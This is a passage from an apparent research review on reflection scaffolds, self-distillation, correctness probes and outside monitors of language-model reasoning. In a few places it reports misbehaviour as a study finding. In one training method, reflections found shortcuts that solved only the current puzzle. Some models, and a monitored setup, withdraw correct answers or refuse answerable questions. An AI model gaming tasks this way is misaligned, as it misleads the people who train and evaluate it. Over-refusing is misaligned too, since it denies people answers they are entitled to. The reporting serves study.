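| 50% to 80% | 41 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Below 50% | 60 | 12.5% | 12.3% |

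The loss per question was largest in the middle group, where the model was often wrong but could answer correctly. Reflection made almost no difference on the hardest questions, and Kang and colleagues similarly found few repairs on the AIME. However, the middle group has only 41 questions. Grouping questions by past accuracy also exaggerates the drop in the easy group, because some questions were placed there after lucky runs.

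## How much of a scaffold's benefit can be trained into the model?

Models can keep part of a scaffold's benefit after developers remove it. On puzzles and some agent tasks, models trained on the results of reflection did better even when they no longer reflected. Models trained to reproduce a large search in one output mostly did worse than the search itself. Strong reasoning models also still write better proofs inside an external program than they do alone.

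### Reflecting only during training

Consolidation runs the loop during training, then teaches the model to give the improved answer at once. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, do this in five steps:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. The environment returns a reward and feedback in words, such as a message that the player fell into a hole.
3. If the attempt did not earn full reward, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to change.
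4. The model tries again, with the task and the reflection in its prompt.
5. If the second attempt earns any reward, the model trains to produce it from the original prompt alone.

The loss for the last step is

−E[1(*r*₂ > 0) log π(*y*₂ | *x*)]

where *x* is the task, *y*₂ the second attempt, *r*₂ its reward and π the model's probability of writing that attempt. The indicator 1(*r*₂ > 0) drops attempts that earned nothing. The reflection doesn't appear in the formula, so the model has to learn to act as if it already knew the lesson.

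GRPO also trains both attempts and the reflection. Each reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt, which encourages reflections that help. Successful reflections go into a memory that the model can consult when it writes later ones.

Shi and colleagues used two grid games and HotpotQA, here with a search tool. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The researchers didn't tell the models the rules of the games, and they replaced the usual map symbols with arbitrary letters. The table shows final scores. Game scores are the share of puzzles solved, and HotpotQA scores include partial credit.

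| Model and task | GRPO alone | Full method | No memory | No written reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

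The full method beat GRPO in all six cases with a similar number of attempts per task. Without written reflection, the model still got a second attempt, but saw only the record of the first and a general instruction to do better. On Sokoban, Qwen3-4B reached 0.59 with this version, keeping about two-thirds of the full method's gain over GRPO. On Frozen Lake, the same version did worse than GRPO alone. Memory mattered less, and OLMo-3 did slightly better on Sokoban without it, perhaps because mistaken early reflections stayed in the prompt.

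Shi and colleagues did not test the method without the consolidation step (step 5), so their results don't show how much it contributed. Rewarding good second attempts may also improve first attempts, since the same parameters produce both. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, and every Sokoban puzzle could be solved in at most eight moves. The models may mainly have learned the hidden rules of these games, which is useful but narrower than learning to avoid mistakes in general.

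An early version of the method had the model reflect on its successes too. This made training unstable, and the reflections sometimes contained shortcuts that solved the current puzzle but no other. Shi and colleagues therefore restricted reflection to unsuccessful attempts.

### What should the model train on?

Several related methods also use feedback or reflection during training and leave it out afterwards, but they train the model on different text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds written reflections to SDPO. *Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) revises single actions instead of whole attempts. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models without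 RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains the model only on its own explanations.

| Method | Extra information during training | What the model learns to produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | A reflection on the failed attempt | The successful second attempt |
| SDPO | Feedback, such as a correct solution | Better next-token probabilities along its own attempt |
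| Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation | Feedback, a reflection and a list of past lessons | The same as in SDPO |
| Counterfactual Distillation | Advice about one bad step | The revised action at that step |
| Self-retrospection | The whole attempt and its feedback | The explanation, but none of the actions |

In SDPO, one model plays two roles. The student has only the problem *x*, while the teacher also has the feedback *f*. Both compute next-token probabilities along the student's own attempt *y*. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the loss as

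Σₜ KL(π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<ₜ₎))

KL measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the attempt up to token *t*, and training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Suppose the student writes 26 × 3 = 68 in the pen problem. With the correct solution in its prompt, the teacher would give 78 a higher probability than 68 at that point, so training corrects the slip instead of penalising the whole attempt.

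How well the teacher works depends on the feedback it gets. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt per problem, SDPO no longer had the successful attempts it normally uses as examples, and its performance dropped. In their version, the model explains each failure and keeps a running list of lessons, which the teacher then sees. On Manufactoria, a set of puzzles in an unfamiliar programming language, the untrained model solved 0.4% of the problems, SDPO solved 1.0%, and the version with reflections solved 35.8%. Without the reflections, the share of test cases passed fell from 77% to 51%.

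The advantage was much smaller on a financial labelling task where the model already succeeded often. Accuracy also declined late in training on one of the physics simulation tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once successes become common.

More feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to write low-level GPU code. SDPO averaged 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. The version with feedback did worse in all three runs, although results varied more between runs than between versions.

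Counterfactual Distillation offers the best test of whether removing the reflection from the training prompt matters. The model picks the step where an attempt went wrong and writes a reflection with advice for that step. A program restores the environment to that step, and the model acts again with the reflection in view. Ge and colleagues then trained two copies of a Qwen2.5 model on the same revised actions, one with the reflection still in the prompt and one without it. Neither copy received a reflection during evaluation.

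| Training | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | WebShop, one attempt | WebShop, 128 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO alone | 58.3% | 68.0% | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Advice kept in the prompt | 60.2% | 72.0% | 65.9% | 84.8% |
| Advice removed | 65.3% | 78.4% | 66.4% | 89.2% |

Removing the advice helped on both tasks, though on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model still did no better in a single attempt than one trained with GRPO. A model trained with advice in its prompt presumably learns to follow advice that it won't receive later. The method also needs an environment that a program can rewind, which many real tasks don't allow.

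Self-retrospection departs furthest from imitation. The model attempts a software repair, reads the record of its attempt, explains what mattered, and trains only on the explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks, self-retrospection raised Qwen3.5-4B from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40, a difference of only six tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Light and colleagues report 26.8% for self-retrospection in their abstract but 29.0% in the main text, compared with 25.3% for GRPO.

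The model also trained on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts, and its success rate reached 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. This is weak evidence that it learned tasks it previously couldn't do at all, because a model with a true success rate of 1.75% would still fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. There is stronger evidence of improvement on a third task, where the success rate rose from 2 in 64 (about 3%) to 12%.

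### What can consolidation lose?

A consolidated model may stop checking its work when it stops writing out the checks. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation can make mathematical reasoning shorter but also less accurate, with drops of up to 40%. The paper attributes the loss to fewer expressions of uncertainty. A teacher that has the solution in its prompt is less likely to write "wait", so the student learns to write confidently without having the solution. The paper found that this speeds up learning on a narrow set of problems but hurts performance on unfamiliar ones, where expressing doubt would have led the model to adjust its approach.

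*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drawback in a much simpler setting. The paper counts a slow procedure as internalized only if a new model of the same kind gives the same output on every input, in less time. Its main task is to add as many as 25 numbers and give the remainder after division by some *n*. Small transformers failed to learn this from final answers alone, but learned it easily when the training examples included every running total. The researchers then removed the running totals from the examples one at a time, and many of the models ended up giving the final answer directly, some with only a single layer.

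However, on numbers drawn differently from the training data, accuracy fell as models left out more of the running totals. Models that wrote out every total lost little accuracy. The faster models had not internalized the procedure by the strict definition, because they matched it only on inputs like those in training. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that these models had learned shortcuts.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that consolidation can work perfectly in one case, the parity problem, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain hidden positions in a string are 1. Learning this from strings and answers alone is computationally hard for standard methods. A simplified one-layer transformer can first learn it with the intermediate parities written out, and then, as training removes them, learn to give the correct answer immediately for every string. The proof fixes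 in advance the part of the network that handles each small operation, which they think is the main reason it avoids the loss seen in their experiments.

Consolidation can carry over to related tasks. After training on competitive programming, Ge and colleagues' models beat their starting models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while a Llama 3 model trained with GRPO alone lost 4.2 points. A good score on the training task is therefore not enough to show that consolidation has carried over.

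### Can a model learn to run the whole search?

A developer can instead train the model to write out every step the scaffold would have carried out, as the Kimi Team's flattening argument suggests. Gai and colleagues tested whether a model the same size as the one inside the scaffold can do this.

They first trained a tiny transformer, with 0.68 million parameters, to write 64-character strings of properly nested brackets or to solve Sokoban puzzles on a 5 × 5 grid. One scaffold proposed a step, estimated whether it had lowered the chance of success, and undid steps that looked bad. The other, used only on Sokoban, was A\* search, which keeps a list of reachable positions and always continues from the one with the lowest estimated total number of moves. In A\* search, the transformer only chose which two moves to consider from each position.

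Student models of the same size were then trained on complete records of these searches. Those trained from scratch did worse than the original model without a scaffold. Those that started from the original model stayed close to its accuracy, well below the scaffold's. With A\* search, the scaffold solved about 99% of typical puzzles. Training on twenty times as many records barely helped, and neither longer training nor a different mix of examples closed the gap.

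Larger student models did better. On Sokoban, the largest outperformed the backtracking scaffold. With A\* search, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 but did not close, even for students with at least eight times as many parameters as the model in the scaffold.

A simpler scaffold was also easier to copy. Whenever a checker flagged an error in a bracket string, this scaffold deleted the last four brackets and let the model rewrite them. The original model already scored 94.7%, which left little to gain. The scaffold reached 99.6% with a perfect checker, and a student that wrote its own backtracking commands reached 97.0%. When the four bracket types appeared in unfamiliar proportions, the scaffold scored 87% and the best student 68%. The student still needed a program to delete the brackets on its command, much as in Beresnev and colleagues' method.

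Gai and colleagues varied how many steps a model wrote before answering arithmetic problems with 20 operations. A scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and used an exact checker to pick a correct one. The model alone matched the scaffold only when trained to write at least 19 of the 20 steps.

#### The same gap on competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues then tested Qwen3-1.7B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on competition problems. The model solved about 31% of them in one attempt. In their largest tree of calls, 64 calls each proposed a solution, 16 more each combined four of these solutions, 4 combined the results of those 16, and a final call gave the answer. These 85 calls raised accuracy to 43.6%.

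Student models of the same size, trained to write a whole tree as one transcript, levelled off near 36%, recovering roughly two-fifths of the scaffold's gain. They recovered most of the gain from small trees but did badly once the trees had three levels of combining. Training more of the model's parameters added only about 2 points, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the scaffold.

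The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, was probably better at mathematics before it saw any transcripts, so it could beat the smaller model's scaffold without having learned the search well. Still, the result shows that a developer can reach the same accuracy with either a larger model or more calls to a small one.

### A limit from path-finding

Gai and colleagues argue that a scaffold can compute things that the model inside it cannot represent alone, and prove this for path-finding. Suppose a table lists every pair of junctions in a city and records whether a one-way street runs directly from the first to the second. A model can check for a direct street by looking up one entry, but it may have to combine many entries to decide whether any route leads from the station to the museum, because the route could pass through any number of junctions.

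A scaffold can combine the results of lookups, so the model only has to do the lookups themselves. Starting at the station, the scaffold queries the model about each possible street from there and marks the junctions it can reach. It repeats this from each newly marked junction until it finds no more, then checks whether the museum is marked. For *N* junctions, this takes at most *N*² lookups and a list whose length is proportional to *N*.

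A student without the scaffold has to answer the whole question from the table. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so before it writes its first token it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, no matter how large the city is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything it can compute this way is in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size whose gates can include majority votes.

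Path-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. A machine can solve an NL problem with very little memory if it is allowed to guess and only one possible series of guesses has to succeed. To find a route, it would remember the current junction and guess the next street. The theorem assumes the widely believed conjecture that NL is not contained in TC⁰. If the conjecture is true, no fixed-depth student of this kind can answer the route question correctly for every city.

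The proof also covers students that write a short chain of thought of up to about *c* log₂ *n* tokens, where *n* is the size of the table and *c* is any fixed number. If each token is one of two symbols, there are only about *n* possible chains of log₂ *n* tokens. A fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel, so writing one out doesn't let the student compute anything such a circuit couldn't. A city with 1,000 junctions has a table with a million entries, which puts the limit at about 20*c* tokens. Doubling the table would raise it by only *c* tokens.

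#### How much does the theorem explain?

The theorem does not rule out replacing scaffolds with in-chain reflection, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens and a long enough chain could record the search street by street. Gai and colleagues say that longer chains can exceed the bound, and their arithmetic experiment fits this. The theorem is more of a problem for consolidation, at least in the extreme case where the model answers with little or no written work. But it concerns all possible inputs as they grow without limit, so a model could still answer correctly for nearly every city of ordinary size.

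It doesn't directly explain why those students failed either, because they wrote out whole searches, not chains of logarithmic length, and the Sokoban grid stayed the same size. Limited capacity is a reasonable explanation, since larger students did better, but some scaffolds also had help that the students lacked. Their code tracked the board exactly, and the backtracking scaffolds had a separate verifier. The tree of calls on competition mathematics had no verifier, so the gap between it and its student is better evidence of limited capacity.

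All the students also learned by imitation. Gai and colleagues defend this choice because imitation is provably the best method when capacity isn't a constraint, but they also think their students lacked capacity. A small student that has to copy every step of a search may use capacity on steps it doesn't need, whereas an outcome reward would let it skip them. Both the Stream of Search model and Kumar and colleagues' Gemini did better with reinforcement learning than with imitation alone. Gai and colleagues' results therefore show how hard it is to copy a scaffold's transcripts, which may be harder than learning to match its accuracy.

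### Why do scaffolds still help trained reasoners?

Models that have already learned to check their work can still gain a lot from being told to check it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a critique-and-revise loop around Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, three leading reasoning models of 2025. It works as follows:

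1. The model writes a proof.
2. A second call asks it to review and improve the proof.
3. A call with a different prompt lists every error or gap, without trying to fix any.
4. An optional call removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof using the list, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps failing.

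With any of the three models, the loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Without the loop, the models had scored between 21% and 38% in MathArena's evaluation, even though each had written 32 solutions per problem and picked its best. MathArena also tested the loop on a university competition, where it raised Gemini's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

Repeated checking reduces missed errors only if the checks fail in different ways. If five checks each missed a given flaw 20% of the time, independently of one another, the flaw would pass all five about once in 3,000 times. But a model that consistently fails to recognize the flaw would miss it every time. Huang and Yang thought their verifier rarely missed serious errors, but they didn't measure its accuracy.

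The more recent *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to write Olympiad proofs, first by imitating DeepSeekMath-V2 and then by reinforcement learning with detailed marking schemes. The model scored 40% on a set of Olympiad-level proof problems in a single call, and 57% inside a scaffold. The scaffold writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new ones, and picks a winner by comparing pairs. According to Gai and colleagues, the scaffold uses about 22 times as many tokens as a single call.

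#### Fresh context, more samples or more computation?

A separate call might help because it gives the model a fresh context. The verifier in Huang and Yang's loop reads a finished proof without the reasoning that led to it, so earlier wrong turns can't mislead it. Earlier evidence is mixed. Shao and colleagues' model was too lenient with proofs that it wrote and judged in one output, but the reasoning models in Tsui's test readily corrected planted errors in their own replies. Huang and Yang didn't compare their verifier with the same check inside one chain of reasoning, so the benefit of a fresh context is plausible but unmeasured.

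Independent samples explain some successes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nomos, a system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition. It writes solutions in parallel, scores them and combines the results, with no revision based on feedback. But independent attempts alone can't explain Huang and Yang's result, because the baseline already had 32. Gai and colleagues found no clear gain over one call when QED-Nano wrote four to six proofs and merged them, using five to seven calls, but they did find a clear gain with a tree of 40 calls.

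The total number of tokens doesn't fully explain the gains either. Gemini can use up to 32,768 thinking tokens per call, so 32 attempts could use about a million, yet choosing among 32 attempts scored only 31.6%. Huang and Yang observed that Gemini nearly always used up its limit on the first attempt, which left many proofs unfinished. Choosing among attempts doesn't finish a proof, whereas the second call in their loop and each later revision give the model up to 32,768 more tokens to continue the same one.

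The best-supported explanation is therefore that these scaffolds let a model work on one argument for longer than a single call allows, a limit Shao and colleagues' model had also reached. The size of this effect is uncertain because Huang and Yang did not match total computation between their loop and the baseline.

Longer calls would remove some of the need for scaffolds, but training a model to use them is difficult. Qu and colleagues limited responses in training to 50,000 tokens because learning from much longer ones is too noisy. Training the model to imitate the scaffold's transcripts would not have been practical either. Gai and colleagues estimate that their 40-call tree produces about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what fits in the model's context window.

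Qu and colleagues instead trained QED-Nano with a scaffold. In this scaffold, the model reasons for a while, a summary records its progress, and the next call starts from only the problem and the summary. In a single call, the model did about as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With more calls it did better, and most of its advantage appeared within the first three, the number used in training. Training made the model better at using the scaffold without reducing how much the scaffold helped.

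## Does metacognition move from the system into the model?

Training moves some control over reasoning from the scaffold into the model, mainly control over when to check and when to stop. The case that training also moves monitoring into the model is weaker. In most critique-and-revise loops, the model was already doing the monitoring, and trained models still carry information about their errors that they often don't act on.

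The argument that metacognition has moved has three premises:

1. A scaffolded system monitors and controls its own reasoning.
2. After training, the same functions run without the outside program.
3. Whatever runs within one generation belongs to the model.

If all three hold, metacognition in Nelson and Narens's sense has moved from the combined system of model and program into the model alone.

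### What did the outside program contribute?

In the pen loop, the second call detected that 26 × 3 is not 68. It used the same parameters as the call that made the error, so the model already had the ability to detect it. The program started the error check, selected the text to check and set the stopping rule, which are mostly control functions. The system as a whole monitored itself, but little of that monitoring happened outside the model, so there was little to move into it.

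Other loops do have something more outside the model:

| Loop | Source of the assessment | What training could move into the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model in every role, as in Self-Refine | The model's own parameters | When to check and when to stop |
| A separately trained critic | Another set of parameters | The critic's judgement, as far as the model can learn it |
| A tool, such as the tests in Reflexion | The result of running code | A prediction of the result |

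DeepSeekMath-V2 fits the middle row. Its proof writer learned from a separately trained verifier how to judge proofs, so some monitoring did move into the model. A tool's contribution can't move in the same way, because a model may learn which programs tend to fail but can still miss a failure that the test would have caught.

Some developers attribute the monitoring to the system even when a language model does the judging. Broszio, Hoffmann and Paschke (2026), in *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)*, built a loop that drafts a report, lists missing facts, searches local documents for them and rewrites the draft. An optional judging call matches claims to evidence, and in their design a fixed rule then chooses whether to finish, search again, revise or ask a person. They say "self-reflective" describes this procedure, not a faculty of the model. That fairly describes how the loop is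 controlled, but a model produces both the list of missing facts and the judge's verdicts. In their case studies, the system sometimes attributed statements to the wrong source or made unsafe assumptions. The procedure makes such mistakes easier for a person to find, but they ran no comparison to test whether it reduces them.

Separating monitoring from control also makes both easier to observe. In each round of the loop described in *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (2026), a monitor reports whether it found an error, and a controller returns a code for the next action. A researcher can count how often the controller ignored the monitor's report, whereas a single chain of thought contains no such record.

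### Is there monitoring beneath the text?

To perform the same functions after training, the model has to do more than write reflective text. Many written checks have almost no effect on the answer, so researchers have also looked for monitoring in the model's activations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied five models distilled from R1, as well as QwQ-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning. They split each reasoning chain at words such as "wait" and "verify", so that each piece contained an intermediate answer, and had another model grade those answers. They trained a probe to predict the grade from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the piece.

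A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probes reached 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on a logic test. A probe trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56 on the logic test, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

The probe could also save computation. A program ended R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning on MATH as soon as the probe rated an intermediate answer at least 85% likely to be right. This used about 24% fewer tokens than full chains, with an accuracy of 88.2% instead of 88.6%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

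Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode information about correctness but fail to use it efficiently. The saving suggests that the model often had grounds to stop but kept writing. But the probe is separate from the model and was trained on thousands of answers graded against a key, so the probe and its stopping rule are in effect a new scaffold. Their success shows that a scaffold can use this information, but leaves open how much the model itself uses it.

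The same kind of probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, so learning to write long chains of reasoning may strengthen the signal. But the reasoning model in that comparison had learned by imitation, so the result isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

#### What does the probe detect?

A probe can score well just by detecting which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. It found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across different questions after controlling for difficulty. But they could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

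*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B that distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning chains with an AUROC of 0.95. When asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for incorrect ones. The probe scored 0.79 from the first step alone, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. Problem difficulty probably accounts for part of the probe's accuracy.

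They then used the probe to pick the best of 12 attempts at each problem, which holds difficulty constant. Its picks were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than a random pick. The probe did tend to rate wrong attempts worse than right attempts at the same problem, but for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, the difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction.

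Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", because three other interventions failed too:

- Pushing activations away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points.
- Asking the model to retry lowered accuracy by 3 points, and asking only when it was wrong raised it by 1.
- Copying activations from a right attempt into a new one never helped, and at one setting cut the smaller model's accuracy to zero.

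These results show that the signal is hard to exploit from outside. The models may still use it themselves, because an intervention that ruins the output can't show what the undamaged model was doing. All four interventions also used ordinary models, so they provide little evidence about what training on long chains changes.

Probes may also detect whether a model judges its answer to be right, instead of whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at cases where the model confidently misjudged its answer. In those cases, probes trained on correctness often gave higher scores to wrong answers the model accepted than to right answers it rejected. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the part of the signal that tracked self-judgement carried over between mathematics and factual recall,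 but the part that tracked correctness did not.

This is a problem for the claim that a model "knows" when it is right, but less of one for the claim that it monitors itself. Human monitoring is also a judgement that can be wrong, as Nelson and Narens's overconfident learners showed.

Prompting a model to look again doesn't reliably help it use the signal to improve its answers either. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), researchers interrupted a reasoning model with a question about its work. The question changed the model's activations in a way that partly indicated whether it was on the right track, but its answers did not consistently improve. Questions about uncertain points were also likely to make it doubt correct reasoning.

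### Do models act on their confidence?

A behavioural test needs no outside reader because the model itself has to use whatever information it has. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrowed the idea from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose past results appear in the prompt. The model should keep the questions it is likely to get right.

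Many of the models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, did so to a small extent. After Ackerman controlled for surface cues such as topic and question length, the correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer that question never exceeded 0.3. The decision's correlation with the model's confidence, measured from its answer probabilities, reached nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for its team to outscore the better member alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

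The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is told that its previous answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and is asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only three models, all from OpenAI, succeeded on both question sets in a way that simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, could not explain.

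#### Better reasoning, worse self-assessment?

Ackerman found that models seemed to do worse at the Delegate Game in thinking mode, though their answers were so certain that there was little variation to measure. The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, in which Cacioli asks models to keep or withdraw each answer, shows a similar pattern. Qwen 80B Instruct withdrew wrong answers 29.5 percentage points more often than right ones. For Qwen 80B Think, the reasoning version, the difference was 1.5 points, because it kept almost every answer. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers across five tasks, even though it scored 100% on four of them.

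Results from a test like this also depend on whether the model is assessed before or after it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most selective model after answering, with a difference of 39.4 points. In a separate task that let models ask for a hint before answering, it answered 98.6% of the questions without asking for one.

The accuracy and self-monitoring rankings seem nearly unrelated. Cacioli describes them as largely inverted, but the correlation across the 20 models was weakly positive, at 0.16. The three profiles are also somewhat fragile, because moving the cut-offs by 5 points would reclassify about half the models, and each model was given each question only once.

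Sha and colleagues found more direct evidence of a trade-off, summarised in Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition in language models. Long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Distilling a large model's reasoning into a smaller one also impaired this ability. All these experiments used digit-manipulation tasks.

Comparisons like this are easy to misread because a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on how good it is at the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) therefore recommends meta-*d*′, which measures the quality of a model's confidence in the same units as *d*′, its ability at the task. Suppose one model has a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.6, and another has 1 for both. The first model is better at flagging its errors, but its meta-*d*′ is only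 80% of what its task performance would allow, while the second model's is 100%.

Reasoning adds another difficulty. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), whether a problem is solvable may become clear only while a model is solving it, so a test of confidence can mix up monitoring with the reasoning itself. A reasoning model that monitors well could even look worse for that reason. Suppose two models each make slips in 40 of 100 answers and can detect half of them:

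| | Answers at once | Checks within its chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slips repaired before the final answer | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong final answers | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers withdrawn when asked | 20 | 0 |

The second model has already fixed every error it can detect, so it can't detect any of the 20 that remain. Its accuracy is 80% instead of 60%, but its measured sensitivity is zero. Low sensitivity after reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model monitors less during reasoning. Low sensitivity still matters to users, who see only the final answers and get no warning about the wrong ones.

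### An outside monitor still helps

If training had moved all the useful control into the model, adding an outside controller should help little. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a controller on two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The reasoning model pauses about every 256 tokens. A fast decision model called Jev then reads the recent reasoning and a statement about it, and returns the probability *p* that the statement is true. One such statement is that the reasoning identifies missing information but still works toward a definite answer.

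A controller turns these probabilities into a running score *S*:

*S* ← max{0, *S* + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))}

The first time *S* rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder into the chain and resets the score. If *S* later reaches a threshold, the controller ends the reasoning, inserts a statement that the question can't be answered, fills in "I don't know" and lets the model write only the explanation. A *p* of 0.8 adds 1.39 to the score, and a *p* of 0.4 subtracts 0.41. With the threshold of 4 used for Qwen3-8B, three readings of 0.8 after the reminder are enough to end the reasoning.

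On questions with missing or contradictory information, abstention rose from 70.5% to 87.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 38.2% to 59.4% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The models also refused more answerable questions, with rates rising from 2.4% to 8.0% and from 2.1% to 4.8%, respectively. With a different statement, about repeated checks that name no remaining concern, the same system used 36% and 16% fewer tokens on ordinary problems, and average accuracy was slightly higher.

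Qian and colleagues also tested the reminders and takeovers separately, on part of the test set:

| Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside monitor | 72% | 36% |
| Reminders only | 74% | 32% |
| Takeovers only | 89% | 61% |
| Both | 92% | 60% |

Telling the models to reconsider barely changed their behavior. In one case, Qwen3-8B immediately identified that a fraction in the question was incomplete, but it assumed a value and answered after 6,148 tokens. With the monitor running, the controller acted on the model's uncertainty, and the system abstained after 1,392 tokens.

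These results are good evidence that control had not fully moved into these two models. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because both models are distilled. Some increase in abstention was also guaranteed, because the takeover itself supplies the refusal. The takeovers do seem to have been timed with some skill, since correct refusals rose by about 17 and 21 points and mistaken ones by 6 and 3. However, Qian and colleagues did not compare them with takeovers at random moments.

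A prompt can supply some control without any monitor. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) prompted models to plan, check each step while working and evaluate the result. Human raters found an initial error in about 24 of Qwen3-8B's 580 responses under this prompt, and the model improved its answer in 12 of those. Under other prompts, it improved 7 of about 43 responses with an initial error. In those 43 cases, it expressed awareness of a possible error 22 times but correctly located the error only 12 times.

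The counts are small, and a limit of 2,048 tokens probably cut short many of the model's usual chains. Qwen3-8B scored under 6% on the AIME in this study, but 67% on recent AIME problems in Qian and colleagues' tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens. The same instructions lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 81% to 70%, so they are not a general substitute for training.

### Where does the model end?

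Even a single generation requires a sampling routine outside the neural network, so whether everything within that generation belongs to the model depends on whether "the model" includes that routine.

If "the model" means only the parameters, training has made it more likely to produce "wait" after certain text. The checking itself takes place over many tokens and relies on text that the parameters don't contain. With a sampling routine, the parameters can generate tokens, but without the written chain they must recompute any earlier result they need. The pen correction requires the parameters, sampling and chain together. Most people probably mean this combination when they say that a reasoning model checks its work.

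Researchers also divide the chain in different ways. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) puts all the reasoning at the object level and the final answer at the meta level. Monitoring is the answer tokens' attention to important steps, and control is the steady movement of that attention along the solution. In this scheme, a "wait" in the middle of the chain is part of the reasoning being monitored.

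Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask where the mind ends and the world begins. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks things up in a notebook he always carries, much as other people consult their memories. They propose a parity test, under which a process outside the head should count as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

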